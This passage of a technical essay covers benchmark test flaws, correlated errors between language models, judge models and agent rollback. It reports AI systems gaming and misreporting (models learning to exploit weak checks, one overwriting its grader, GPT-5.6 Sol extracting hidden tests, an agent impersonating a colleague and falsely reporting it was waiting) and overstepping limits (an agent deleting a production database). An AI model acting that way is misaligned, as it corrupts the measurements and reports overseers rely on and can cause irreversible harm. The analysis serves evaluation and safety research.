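OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the benchmark's tests. OpenAI's researchers picked the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI reports serious flaws in 82 of these problems (59.4 percent), which is about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The rate among the other 362 problems is unknown, and is probably lower for this kind of flaw, because the audit concentrated on problems that models often failed.

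In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. Retrying hardly helps, since every new attempt would have to guess the name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

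OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4 percent broken, and software engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. The engineers identified weak tests, which let incomplete work pass, as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the problems, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent.

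These audits started partly from models' failures, which reveal false rejections more readily than false acceptances. Searching directly for weak tests finds more of them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 problems from a revised version of SWE-bench Pro and found 23 that were wrong or that a model could pass without doing the work. However, models don't always cheat on problems that allow it. The researchers also replayed 142 successful runs from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, and found only four false passes.

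All of these are benchmark tests. Developers wrote most of them to check one particular patch, and the benchmark makers later applied them to patches by other people or models. A company that writes an acceptance test for its own system can fit the test to the task and correct the test when it gives a wrong result, so its error rates could be much lower. But SWE-bench Verified had already been cleaned up, with three experts reviewing each of 1,699 problems and 500 kept. A team that has not measured the error rates of its own tests has little reason to assume they are lower.

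The first audit also found that GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2 passed because its training data included the software's published history, and its written reasoning shows that it drew the parameter from there.

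### When the model aims at the test

The formula for accepted answers treats *g* as fixed. This is reasonable if the model produces answers without regard to the test, but many systems show the model which tests failed and ask it to try again, and others train it on the test results. A program for the median could then return 2 for the list [1, 2, 9] and 5 for the list [7, 4, 5], and do nothing useful with any other list. The unit tests in the example accept every program of this kind, so *g* is 1 for these programs.

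Many developers now train language models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage from a faulty check depends less on how often it errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40 percent of the questions. The model still scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. In another study, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and 0.6 percent of its answers were right, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound checker.

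A weak test does not always have this effect. The model has to come across the loophole often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it. In the same experiments, the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In another study, a model trained on MBPP's weak tests had an inflated training score, but its accuracy on other problems did not fall, and incorrect programs that passed the tests did not become more common over 800 training steps. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used models from the Qwen family and most of the tasks were mathematical.

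The worst results came when the model could change the test. In one experiment, a small model learned to overwrite the program that graded it. It cheated in 99.9 percent of attempts, and only 1.2 percent of its answers were right. A faulty alternate that can overwrite the recovery cache is dangerous for the same reason, because it can corrupt the mechanism meant to protect against its faults.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. On one task, some of the model's intermediate submissions contained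 hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts where the model cheated.

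| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. An automatic test that accepted the cheating attempts would have made the model look more than 20 times as capable as it did under METR's usual rule. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on METR having found all the cheating, and it counts tasks as failed if the model cheated on them but could have solved them honestly. METR also says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so *g* may change with the prompt even if the model and the test stay the same.

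Designers can make cheating harder by keeping the test's code and expected answers where the model cannot reach them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of agents that use software tools, in which closing loopholes in the graders cut successful exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing the number of tasks solved. Designers can also use one set of tests for training and another for accepting work. If they train on both, passing the second set is no longer independent evidence that the work is right.

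## From 2023: using a second model as the alternate or the judge

Many language model outputs, such as medical advice or a contract summary, cannot be checked with a unit test, so developers often have a second model judge them. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) call this the standard practice and cite a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. A second model can also be the alternate, which supplies another answer when the system rejects the first. In either role, it is useful only where it does not repeat the primary model's mistakes.

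Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, and each gets 10 percent of them wrong.

| | Independent errors | Second model fails on 60% of the first one's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only one right | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |

A recovery block with these two models and a perfect acceptance test fails only when both models are wrong. Both are wrong on 1 percent of questions if their errors are independent and on 6 percent if the errors overlap as in the last column. With that overlap, the pair still fails less often than one model alone, but a designer who assumed independence would underestimate its failure rate by a factor of six.

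### What a second attempt shares with the first

| Alternate | Shared with the primary | Different from the primary |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample from the same model | Training data, training method, prompt | Random choices made while writing |
| The same model with a rephrased prompt | Training data, training method, gaps in the request | Wording |
| A model from another developer | Much of the public training text, similar methods, the request | Private data, details of design and training |
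| A conventional program | The request and the input data | The method of reaching an answer |

All four can fail when a request is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks when a 90-day notice dated 03/04/2027 runs out. The date means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, and two models may both choose the wrong one. A calendar program counts 90 days correctly, but somebody has to decide which date to enter.

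A second sample from the same model tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, poses each question twice with different sets of documents. Depending on the model, an error on the second set was between 3.0 and 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first as after a right answer. A retry can still help, even at the highest ratio. If a model fails on 5 percent of second attempts after a success, it fails on 54 percent after an error, so the retry succeeds nearly half the time.

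Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that the correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated samples from one strong model and 0.42 for six different models of similar accuracy. Combining the answers of three different models was 2.7 percentage points more accurate, on average, than combining three samples from the strongest model. The advantage was smaller on a set of mathematics problems, where it could have been due to chance.

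### Changing the prompt, the language or the model

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured which of these changes makes programs fail on different inputs. They had 12 models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. They used three prompts: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. After discarding programs that failed any of three basic tests, they ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem and simulated majority votes among three or five programs.

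Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. This was less than half of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The table shows the share of that possible gain that voting achieved with three programs.

| What varies | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
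| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model made the most difference, and rephrasing the prompt made almost none. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59 percent of the possible gain. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone, compared with 0.97 for the strongest pair. A team should therefore compare a group of models with its best member, since beating the average member is much easier.

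Programs that fail on different inputs may still share the same underlying mistake. For one problem about how values connect on a grid, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 faulty programs, but most had failed because they relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored its layout. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a backup is most likely to be needed. The study left out the largest models of its time, and contest problems are much better specified than most software, so failures in ordinary projects may overlap more.

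### Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave AI agents the missile-interceptor specification that Knight and Leveson had given to students. They used 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in five agent systems. Each model wrote one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the original test of 200 random trials, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million inputs.

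The programs were good, and 27 of them never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. One bad program makes this ratio of 3.7 lower than the students' ratio of ten. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, nearly always alone, which raised the expected number of joint failures. Without it, the expected number would be about 31, and the observed number would still be at least 419.

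The published counts of matching pairs imply that 16 of the other 20 faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs, even though they were written in three different languages. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), a circle of radius 2 is large enough, but the circle through all three has radius 2.5. If the limit is 2.2, the faulty programs wrongly answer that the points do not fit.

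Another group of failures came from the specification, which left open which of two equivalent ways of measuring an angle to use. The two gave different answers after the prescribed rounding. A second model cannot resolve such an ambiguity, but a disagreement between two models may reveal it.

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. The bad program alone contributed 218 of the 387, and any two sound programs outvote it. All the others contributed 169, compared with the 131 that remained after voting, so voting did little about the shared mistakes. The result supports voting as protection against one unusually poor program when a team cannot tell beforehand which program that is.

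### Different models, same wrong answer

When two models are both wrong, a system that compares their answers can still detect a problem if the answers differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, with up to ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

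When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Using a second model from another company therefore does not guarantee different mistakes.

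These figures are for a second model that serves as a simple judge, answering each question itself and accepting the primary's answer only if the two match. In the example with overlapping errors, both models are wrong on 60 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, the judge accepts 36 of the primary's 100 wrong answers and rejects the other 64, so *g* is 0.36. It also rejects 40 of the 900 right ones, so *r* is 0.04. Even with this overlap, only 4 percent of the 896 accepted answers are wrong, compared with 10 percent without the judge.

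The overlap can be larger in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases, and all seven failed on 11 of them. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. The test uses unusual cases, so it exaggerates how often the systems fail in ordinary practice, but those are also the cases on which a doctor might want a second opinion. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

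### When no alternate is right

In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. A majority vote misses the right answer when most models make the same mistake, but a recovery block with a perfect acceptance test would select it. The models were diverse enough to be useful as alternates, but the system lacked a way to recognise the right answer.

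Any such system is limited by the share of questions that every alternate gets wrong. Chen measured this share for 67 AI models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AI models had predicted only 2.3 percent.

Correlations between pairs cannot determine this share. Suppose that each of three models fails on two of four questions, and each pair fails together on one. The failures can fall in two ways:

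- All three models fail on question 1, and a different one fails on each of the other questions. A recovery block with a perfect test fails on one question in four.
- A different pair fails on each of questions 1, 2 and 3, and nobody fails on question 4. The recovery block never fails.

A designer with three or more alternates therefore has to measure how often they all fail together.

Multiple-choice tests make this share look smaller than it is. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. At least one model was right on nearly every question when options were given, but every model was wrong on 10 questions without them. When dozens of models choose among a few options, one may be right by luck, so the 98.4 percent in the Colombian study is probably too high for questions clients ask in their own words.

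### How a judge model works

A judge model usually receives the request, the answer and some criteria. Pombal and colleagues gave the judge a conversation and a single criterion, such as a sentence being all in lower case, and asked for a verdict of true or false. Other judges score an answer on a scale or choose the better of two answers, and many write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

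Developers can also train a model as a judge. They collect answers that tests or people have marked right or wrong, and train the model to predict the mark. The model typically gives a score, so the designer has to choose a threshold, as with the monitors for perception models.

To measure *g* and *r*, developers need answers whose correctness they have established without the judge. Pombal and colleagues took programming problems with 5,685 hidden unit tests and had each judge predict whether a given program would pass each test. Running the program gave the true result. They used the same 12 models to write and judge the programs, so they could compare each model's judgments of its own programs with its judgments of other models' programs.

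GPT-5's verdicts were right 97 percent of the time, the best of the 12. But its *g* was 20 times as high for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. If it wrongly passed 1 percent of the failures in unrelated models' programs, for example, it would pass 20 percent of the failures in its own. The ratio was about 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while one large Qwen model showed no such bias.

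A strong model's mistakes may be harder to detect, whichever model judges them. To test this, the researchers grouped the programs by how often all the judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups but fell to zero in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains at most part of the effect.

Researchers call a model's tendency to favor its own output self-preference. It can arise without any preference, because a model that overlooked an edge case while writing a program may overlook it again while judging the program. The primary and the acceptance test then share a fault, a case that Arlat and colleagues classed as catastrophic.

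Other measures of self-preference can be misleading. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, so researchers need an independent measure of quality. Even then, measures can disagree. In the medical evaluation in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a judge called Terra had the most negative bias when researchers compared the scores it gave its own answers with other judges' scores, yet it ranked its own answers above 93.7 percent of competing ones. For an acceptance test, the relevant measure is *g* for the primary that the judge will check.

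### Judging a task that is hard for the judge

A judge that compares answers with its own will reject correct answers to questions it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. If a team replaces its primary with a better model and keeps the old judge, a larger share of the judge's rejections may be wrong.

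*Variation in Verification* (2025) distinguished two causes of error in judges that reason before giving a verdict. The judges were worse at recognising right answers on harder problems, which raises *r*, and worse at detecting wrong answers written by a stronger model, which raises *g*. Iyengar found the same with unit tests.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models gained little from checking their own solutions on any of the tasks tested, although developers often hope that checking an answer will be easier than producing it, as it is for a sorted list. Stronger models were less useful as judges of their own work but more useful as judges of models from other families. These results favour a strong judge from another developer, although the overlap Kim and colleagues found among accurate models limits how much it can add.

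Checking is easy only with a suitable method. On instructions that a program can verify exactly, such as not using commas, the 12 judges in the study by Pombal and colleagues were right between 81 and 91 percent of the time. In the programming task, Gemma 3 4B, one of the two smallest judges, was right only 46 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. An ordinary program gives the right verdict at once for both tasks, so a judge model should be kept for criteria that no program can check.

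### Making the judge more independent

Several judges can vote on a verdict. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families and found that the panel was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, though some bias remained. Most of the benefit came from including accurate judges, and less from including different families. When the judges disagreed about a criterion, their verdicts on it were more likely to be biased, so a system could send those cases to a person.

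A system can also approach the same question by another route. Suppose a model puts the chance of snow tomorrow at 30 percent, the chance of a late train at 80 percent if it snows, and at 20 percent if it does not. Together, these imply that the train will be late with probability

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

If the model gives 60 percent when asked directly, at least one of its answers must be wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tried this check on seven models and found that answers with a large gap between the two routes had two to five times the error of consistent ones. The check needs neither a second model nor the true answer, so this is one case where questioning the same model differently provides new information. But the check cannot detect mistakes that are consistent with one another, and which of the two conflicting answers to trust depends on the model.

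A judge can examine how the primary reached its answer as well as the answer. In one *ClinEdge* case, all seven systems chose the right option, but three had misread the image. A judge that compared only the chosen options would have accepted all seven. To catch the three that misread the image, the judge would need to have the image and read it correctly.

As with unit tests, developers have to check the judge again when the primary changes, because a change in writing style alone might alter how the judge scores the work. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes doing this for every update to an agent. Developers draw fresh examples, compare the judge's scores with those of a trusted procedure, such as expert review, and adjust for the difference when deciding whether to keep the update. Lonkar tested the statistics in a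 simulation but not on a real agent, and developers still have to use the expensive procedure that the judge was meant to replace for at least a sample of the work.

The most promising source of independence may be evidence that the primary had but did not use. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. They estimate that independent judges reading the unused evidence could have caught most of the errors, but they did not run such judges, and a language model annotated the runs. They studied only failed runs, so their data cannot show how often the same judges would interrupt a run that was going well.

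In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A judge that compared the message's recipient with the original instruction could have ended the wait, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

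## From 2024: undoing the actions of an AI agent

When a language model writes a faulty program, the system can discard the text, but an agent acts through tools, so its mistakes can remain after the run ends, as the renamed account did in the simulated software company. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79 percent of respondents had reversed something an agent had done.

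### What an agent's state consists of

Wu and colleagues examined 12 agent systems that can return to a checkpoint, the usual name for a recovery point in this field. They sorted the systems by what a rollback restores, and their categories are the first three rows of the table. None of these checkpoints covers remote services.

| Part of the state | How a system saves it | How a system restores it |
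|---|---|---|
| Conversation and position in the task | It writes the messages, intermediate results and pending steps to a database. | It loads them and runs the later steps again, including calls to the model. |
| Files | It copies them to a separate store before or after the agent changes them. | It puts the old versions back. |
| Running programs | It pauses the agent's isolated computing environment and copies the memory and disk. | It starts a new environment from the copy. |
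| Remote services, such as a mailbox or a bank | It usually cannot. | It can only send another request, such as a refund. |

LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, saves only the conversation and the position in the task. The coding agent Cline also saves files, and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, a cloud service in which agents run programs, copies running programs too, but only when the developer chooses. Restoring one part without the others can produce a combination that never existed, such as this morning's files with this afternoon's conversation.

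A system also has to keep its checkpoints long enough. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared after another 67 percent of the run. In a run of 100 steps, the error would occur at step 18 and the symptom would appear at about step 85. By then, a system that saved every step but kept only the last 20 checkpoints would have none from before the error.

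### Files, a database and an email

Suppose a company has overcharged 40 customers by £2 each. An agent has to write a script that calculates the credits, apply them in the company's database and email each customer. It misplaces a decimal point, so every customer receives £20 instead of £2.

| Action | What restoring the agent's files undoes | What else the company must do | What to test beforehand |
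|---|---|---|---|
| Write the script | The whole change | Nothing | Nothing, since a test afterwards is soon enough |
| Credit the accounts | Nothing | Take £18 back from each account | Whether each credit equals that customer's overcharge |
| Send the emails | Nothing | Send a correction | Whether each email has the right recipient and amount |

Only the script behaves like a variable in a recovery block. The database is an intermediate case, because a program can usually make a group of changes provisionally and then confirm or cancel them all together. The acceptance test belongs between those two steps. Once the program confirms the changes, the company must rely on compensation, which may fail if a customer has already spent the money.

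The company can't take back an email, but the system can hold emails as drafts until the database changes have passed their test. Verhofstad's printer manager held back pages in the same way.

A weak test does more harm at these later steps. If the test checked only that the credits added up to £80, it would pass a script that gave £4 to half the customers and nothing to the rest. A second attempt could correct the script, but the emails would already have given 40 customers wrong information.

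Restoring only the files can also make matters worse. If the agent rolls back the files, corrects the script and runs it again, each customer receives another £2 and now has £22. The new script is correct, so a test of the script alone would pass. To avoid this, the agent has to check the current balances before it acts, or use a record of past credits that the rollback does not change.

### Trying again with a note about the failure

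The classical recovery block hides a failed attempt from the next alternate. Two agent systems of 2026 deliberately break this rule.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the conversation and the files together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which ideas were wrong. The system restores the files and the conversation from that checkpoint, then adds the note to the conversation.

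The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Each time the agent submitted its work, a conventional program checked the requirements in order and described the first one the work did not meet. A run failed once the same requirement had stopped five submissions in a row. The table shows results for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, with task counts calculated from the published percentages.

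| What the system did after a failure | Tasks completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue from where it was | 51 | 62.2% |
| Restored files and conversation, and kept the note | 72 | 87.8% |
| Restored files and conversation, without a note | 42 | 51.2% |
| Restored the files but left the failed attempt in the conversation | 54 | 65.9% |
| Restored the conversation but left the files as they were | 36 | 43.9% |

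Hiding the failed attempt completely, as a recovery block does, gave a worse result than not going back at all, probably because the same model made the next attempt. In their main comparison, Zhuang and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely output, so a model returned to an identical state would tend to repeat its choice. A recovery block runs a different program instead. The result therefore doesn't refute the classical rule, but it shows how much the rule depends on having a different alternate.

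Leaving the whole failed attempt in the conversation worked much worse than leaving a short note. Zhuang and colleagues suggest the old actions and conclusions interfere with later decisions.

One task, run with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, shows what a well-placed checkpoint saves. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files without altering them, including six that had been deliberately damaged. An agent that could not go back ran the cataloguing program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. It later made new damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. A second agent restarted from the beginning 26 times with notes from its earlier attempts. Each restart recovered the files but lost the finished repairs, and the agent never met all the requirements. An agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake,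 but it returned to the moment before cataloguing, with its repairs intact, and chose the right mode.

These results come from favourable conditions. The program that guided the agent also determined the final score, so the acceptance test never passed a result that the score counted as wrong. Few real tasks come with such a test. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was smaller, from 78.7 to 83.1 percent, and restarting with notes scored 70.8 percent, which was worse than continuing.

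### What a note may carry

A note can mislead the agent if it describes a state that no longer exists. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, therefore separate lasting knowledge from claims about the present. Their system keeps the goal, facts about how the environment works, milestones that earlier attempts reached, and an explanation of the latest failure. Suppose an agent in a simulated house takes a key from a kitchen drawer and the system then rolls back. The note may record that the key was in the drawer, but not that the agent is holding it.

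Yu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, using the model DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 67.9% |
| Note without rollback | 70.5% |
| Rollback without note | 69.4% |
| Both | 76.8% |

Each part alone added less than 3 percentage points, and together they added almost 9. As in the AgentRewind experiment, the note mattered, although here rollback without a note did no harm.

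The reviewer that decides when the agent should roll back is the same language model as the agent, so the acceptance test has little independence. The timing of reviews made a large difference. When they came at fixed intervals instead of adapting to how the run was going, the system rolled back more often and completed only 69.0 percent of tasks. An earlier method, GA-Rollback, rolled back about three times per task and completed 53.5 percent, well below the ordinary agent. An unnecessary rollback is a false rejection. It discards finished work, and the agent has to use some of its limited steps to redo it.

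The note can also pass on a mistake. An agent that blames the wrong cause may rule out an approach that would have worked, and Yu and colleagues describe runs in which a wrong diagnosis led the agent back to an approach that had already failed. In both experiments the same model made every attempt, so the results don't show whether a different model would benefit from the note or repeat its error.

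Many failures require changing the agent's plan more than restoring its state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A note could help with a bad plan if the agent recognises the plan as the cause.

### Saving only what has passed a test

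AgentRewind saves a checkpoint at every decision, whether or not the work so far is sound. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) saves one only after a test. Its agent installs everything a software project needs to run, and mistakes in this work often appear late. In one example, an agent installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript programs. The installation succeeded, but the version was wrong for the project, and the failure appeared seven commands later. Undoing the last command would have left the wrong version in place, and starting again would have lost the earlier steps that had worked.

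HerAgent groups the commands into blocks by purpose, such as installing a programming language or the project's libraries. The model writes the commands for each block and a check on the result.

1. The system runs a block and its check. If both succeed, it saves a copy of the whole environment.
2. If either fails, the agent tries out repairs. The system writes a successful repair into the block's script, returns to the previous checkpoint and runs the corrected block from there.
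3. If the evidence points to an earlier block, the system returns to the checkpoint before that block and discards everything after it.
4. When every block has passed, the system runs the complete script in a clean environment.

With the model GPT-4.1, HerAgent set up 70.4 percent of 54 projects in the SetupBench benchmark, compared with a published figure of 46.3 percent for the general coding agent OpenHands. But Li and colleagues counted a project as a success if any of three runs succeeded. Single runs of HerAgent succeeded on 48 to 65 percent of projects, so the extra attempts may account for part of the lead.

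The researchers also tested variations on the design with GPT-5.4. The full system succeeded on 90.7 percent of the projects. When the researchers divided the commands into eight arbitrary groups, it succeeded on 48.1 percent. When the agent repaired the running environment but did not write the repair into the script, it succeeded on only 25.9 percent, because the clean run at the end did not include the repair. When the model rewrote each failed block from scratch, the success rate was 74.1 percent, which suggests that a failed attempt often contains work worth keeping. The system rarely needed to go back to an earlier block. It did so in 20 cases across four benchmarks, and 14 of them succeeded.

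The published percentages also give a rough idea of how good the checks were. HerAgent's own checks passed a setup for 52 of the 54 projects, but only 49 passed the benchmark's test. The agent's checks had approved three of the five projects that failed. Five cases are too few to estimate *g* reliably, but they show that a checkpoint can pass its test and still be unsound. One model wrote both the commands and the checks, so the same misunderstanding could affect both.

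A checkpoint can also stop being suitable after the system has saved it. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that saves an approved document as version A and then an experimental edit as version B, which fails a required check. If a later step fails, the agent should return to A. In four such test cases, a system that always restored the newest checkpoint chose B every time. It then repaired B and delivered an acceptable document, so a test of the final result would not have revealed the bad choice. Zhang and Liu built these cases to show that this can happen, so the cases don't show how often it does.

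They also argue that recovery needs a safe next action as well as a sound checkpoint. An agent can usually read a file twice without harm, but it should not repeat a request that may already have gone through, even from a state that everyone has approved. Sometimes it should stop and ask a person.

### When a correct restore does harm

A system can restore exactly what it saved and still put the agent in a dangerous position. Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which this happens, illustrated here with simple examples:

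- The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's state. The system restores old files but keeps the record of a security scan that approved the newer ones.
- The checkpoint combines parts from different moments. The task list marks a report as finished, but the saved folder has only half of it.
- The outside world has changed. The agent resumes with a permission that an administrator has since withdrawn.
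- The model chooses differently the second time. A user approved one action, and the approval now covers another.
- The checkpoint has no record of an outside effect. The agent paid an invoice after the save, so after the restore it pays again.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated three consequences in working agent systems: a system treated malicious code as if it had passed a check, mail went to someone without authorisation, and a payment went out twice. None of these required anyone to tamper with the checkpoint or the recovery software. The researchers then analysed 1,735 runs across five systems and found such failures in very different designs. The type of failure depended on what each system restored.

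A payment can also go out twice without any rollback. Jarmak describes a worker process that sends a request, receives confirmation and crashes before recording it. The system then finds an unfinished step and sends the request again. If the process instead records the step first, it may crash before sending the request, and the payment never goes out.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that the system attaches to the request. If the receiving service has already received the label, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes each request from scratch, so a label calculated from the request's wording may not match the first one. The label should instead identify the step in the task, such as the payment of invoice 118. The system must also keep the label where a rollback cannot erase it. Zhang and Liu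 store their record of past actions outside the restorable state for the same reason.

Some services do not recognise such labels, so the system has to find out what happened or treat the outcome as unknown. Jarmak showed the danger of guessing by stopping a process just after it had requested that a code-hosting service merge a change into a project. A simple version sent the request again and reported success. A guarded version treated the outcome as unknown, so it sent only one request, alerted a person and marked the task as failed. This was a single demonstration, but the failure report was more useful because it showed that someone needed to check the outcome.

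### When agents work together

Rollback can spread between agents as it does between other processes. Suppose a coding agent renames a function and informs a second agent, which updates the manual. If the coding agent then rolls back the change, the manual is wrong, and so is anything a third agent has based on it. This is Randell's domino effect, which his conversations were designed to limit.

AgentRewind, HerAgent and the system by Yu and colleagues each restore a single agent. In the general model that Wu and colleagues use, an agent outside the checkpoint may keep its current state and so continue to act on a message that the restored agent has no record of sending. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists the rollback of memory shared by several agents as an open problem.

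### A database deleted in nine seconds

Jarmak recounts an incident from spring 2026 in which an agent deleted a company's production database in nine seconds. The operators could not recover the backups either, because the agent's credentials for the live database also gave it access to the backup store. The details rest on one practitioner's public account.

A checkpoint of the agent's files and conversation would not have helped, because the data were in a remote service. The backups were the recovery point, and the component that failed could destroy them. The Newcastle group faced the same danger, because a faulty alternate could overwrite the recovery cache. Jarmak proposes giving the agent no credential, direct or indirect, that can delete backups or shorten their retention period. The agent can still read when the last backup ran and whether a trial restore succeeded. Instructing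 the agent not to delete anything is no substitute, because its access stays the same.

An acceptance test that checked only whether the agent finished its task would also be a poor safeguard. Jarmak cites a 2026 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, who ran agents 6,560 times on tasks with built-in risks. The agents did something unsafe in 68.0 percent of runs, and in 66.2 percent of all runs they did something unsafe and also completed the task. Such a test would have passed about 97 percent of the unsafe runs. The tasks were designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, so the 68 percent figure does not apply to ordinary work.

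### How seldom anyone measures recovery

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. That count combines three different abilities: restoring the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished series of steps, and reversing an effect on the outside world, which is the rarest.

Benchmarks give developers little reason to build a way to undo an agent's actions. AppWorld and τ-bench, both published in 2024, let agents take actions that change stored data and check whether those actions were correct. Ding and colleagues note that neither tests whether the agent could trace and undo a wrong action. Detection alone achieved little in the runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the failed runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

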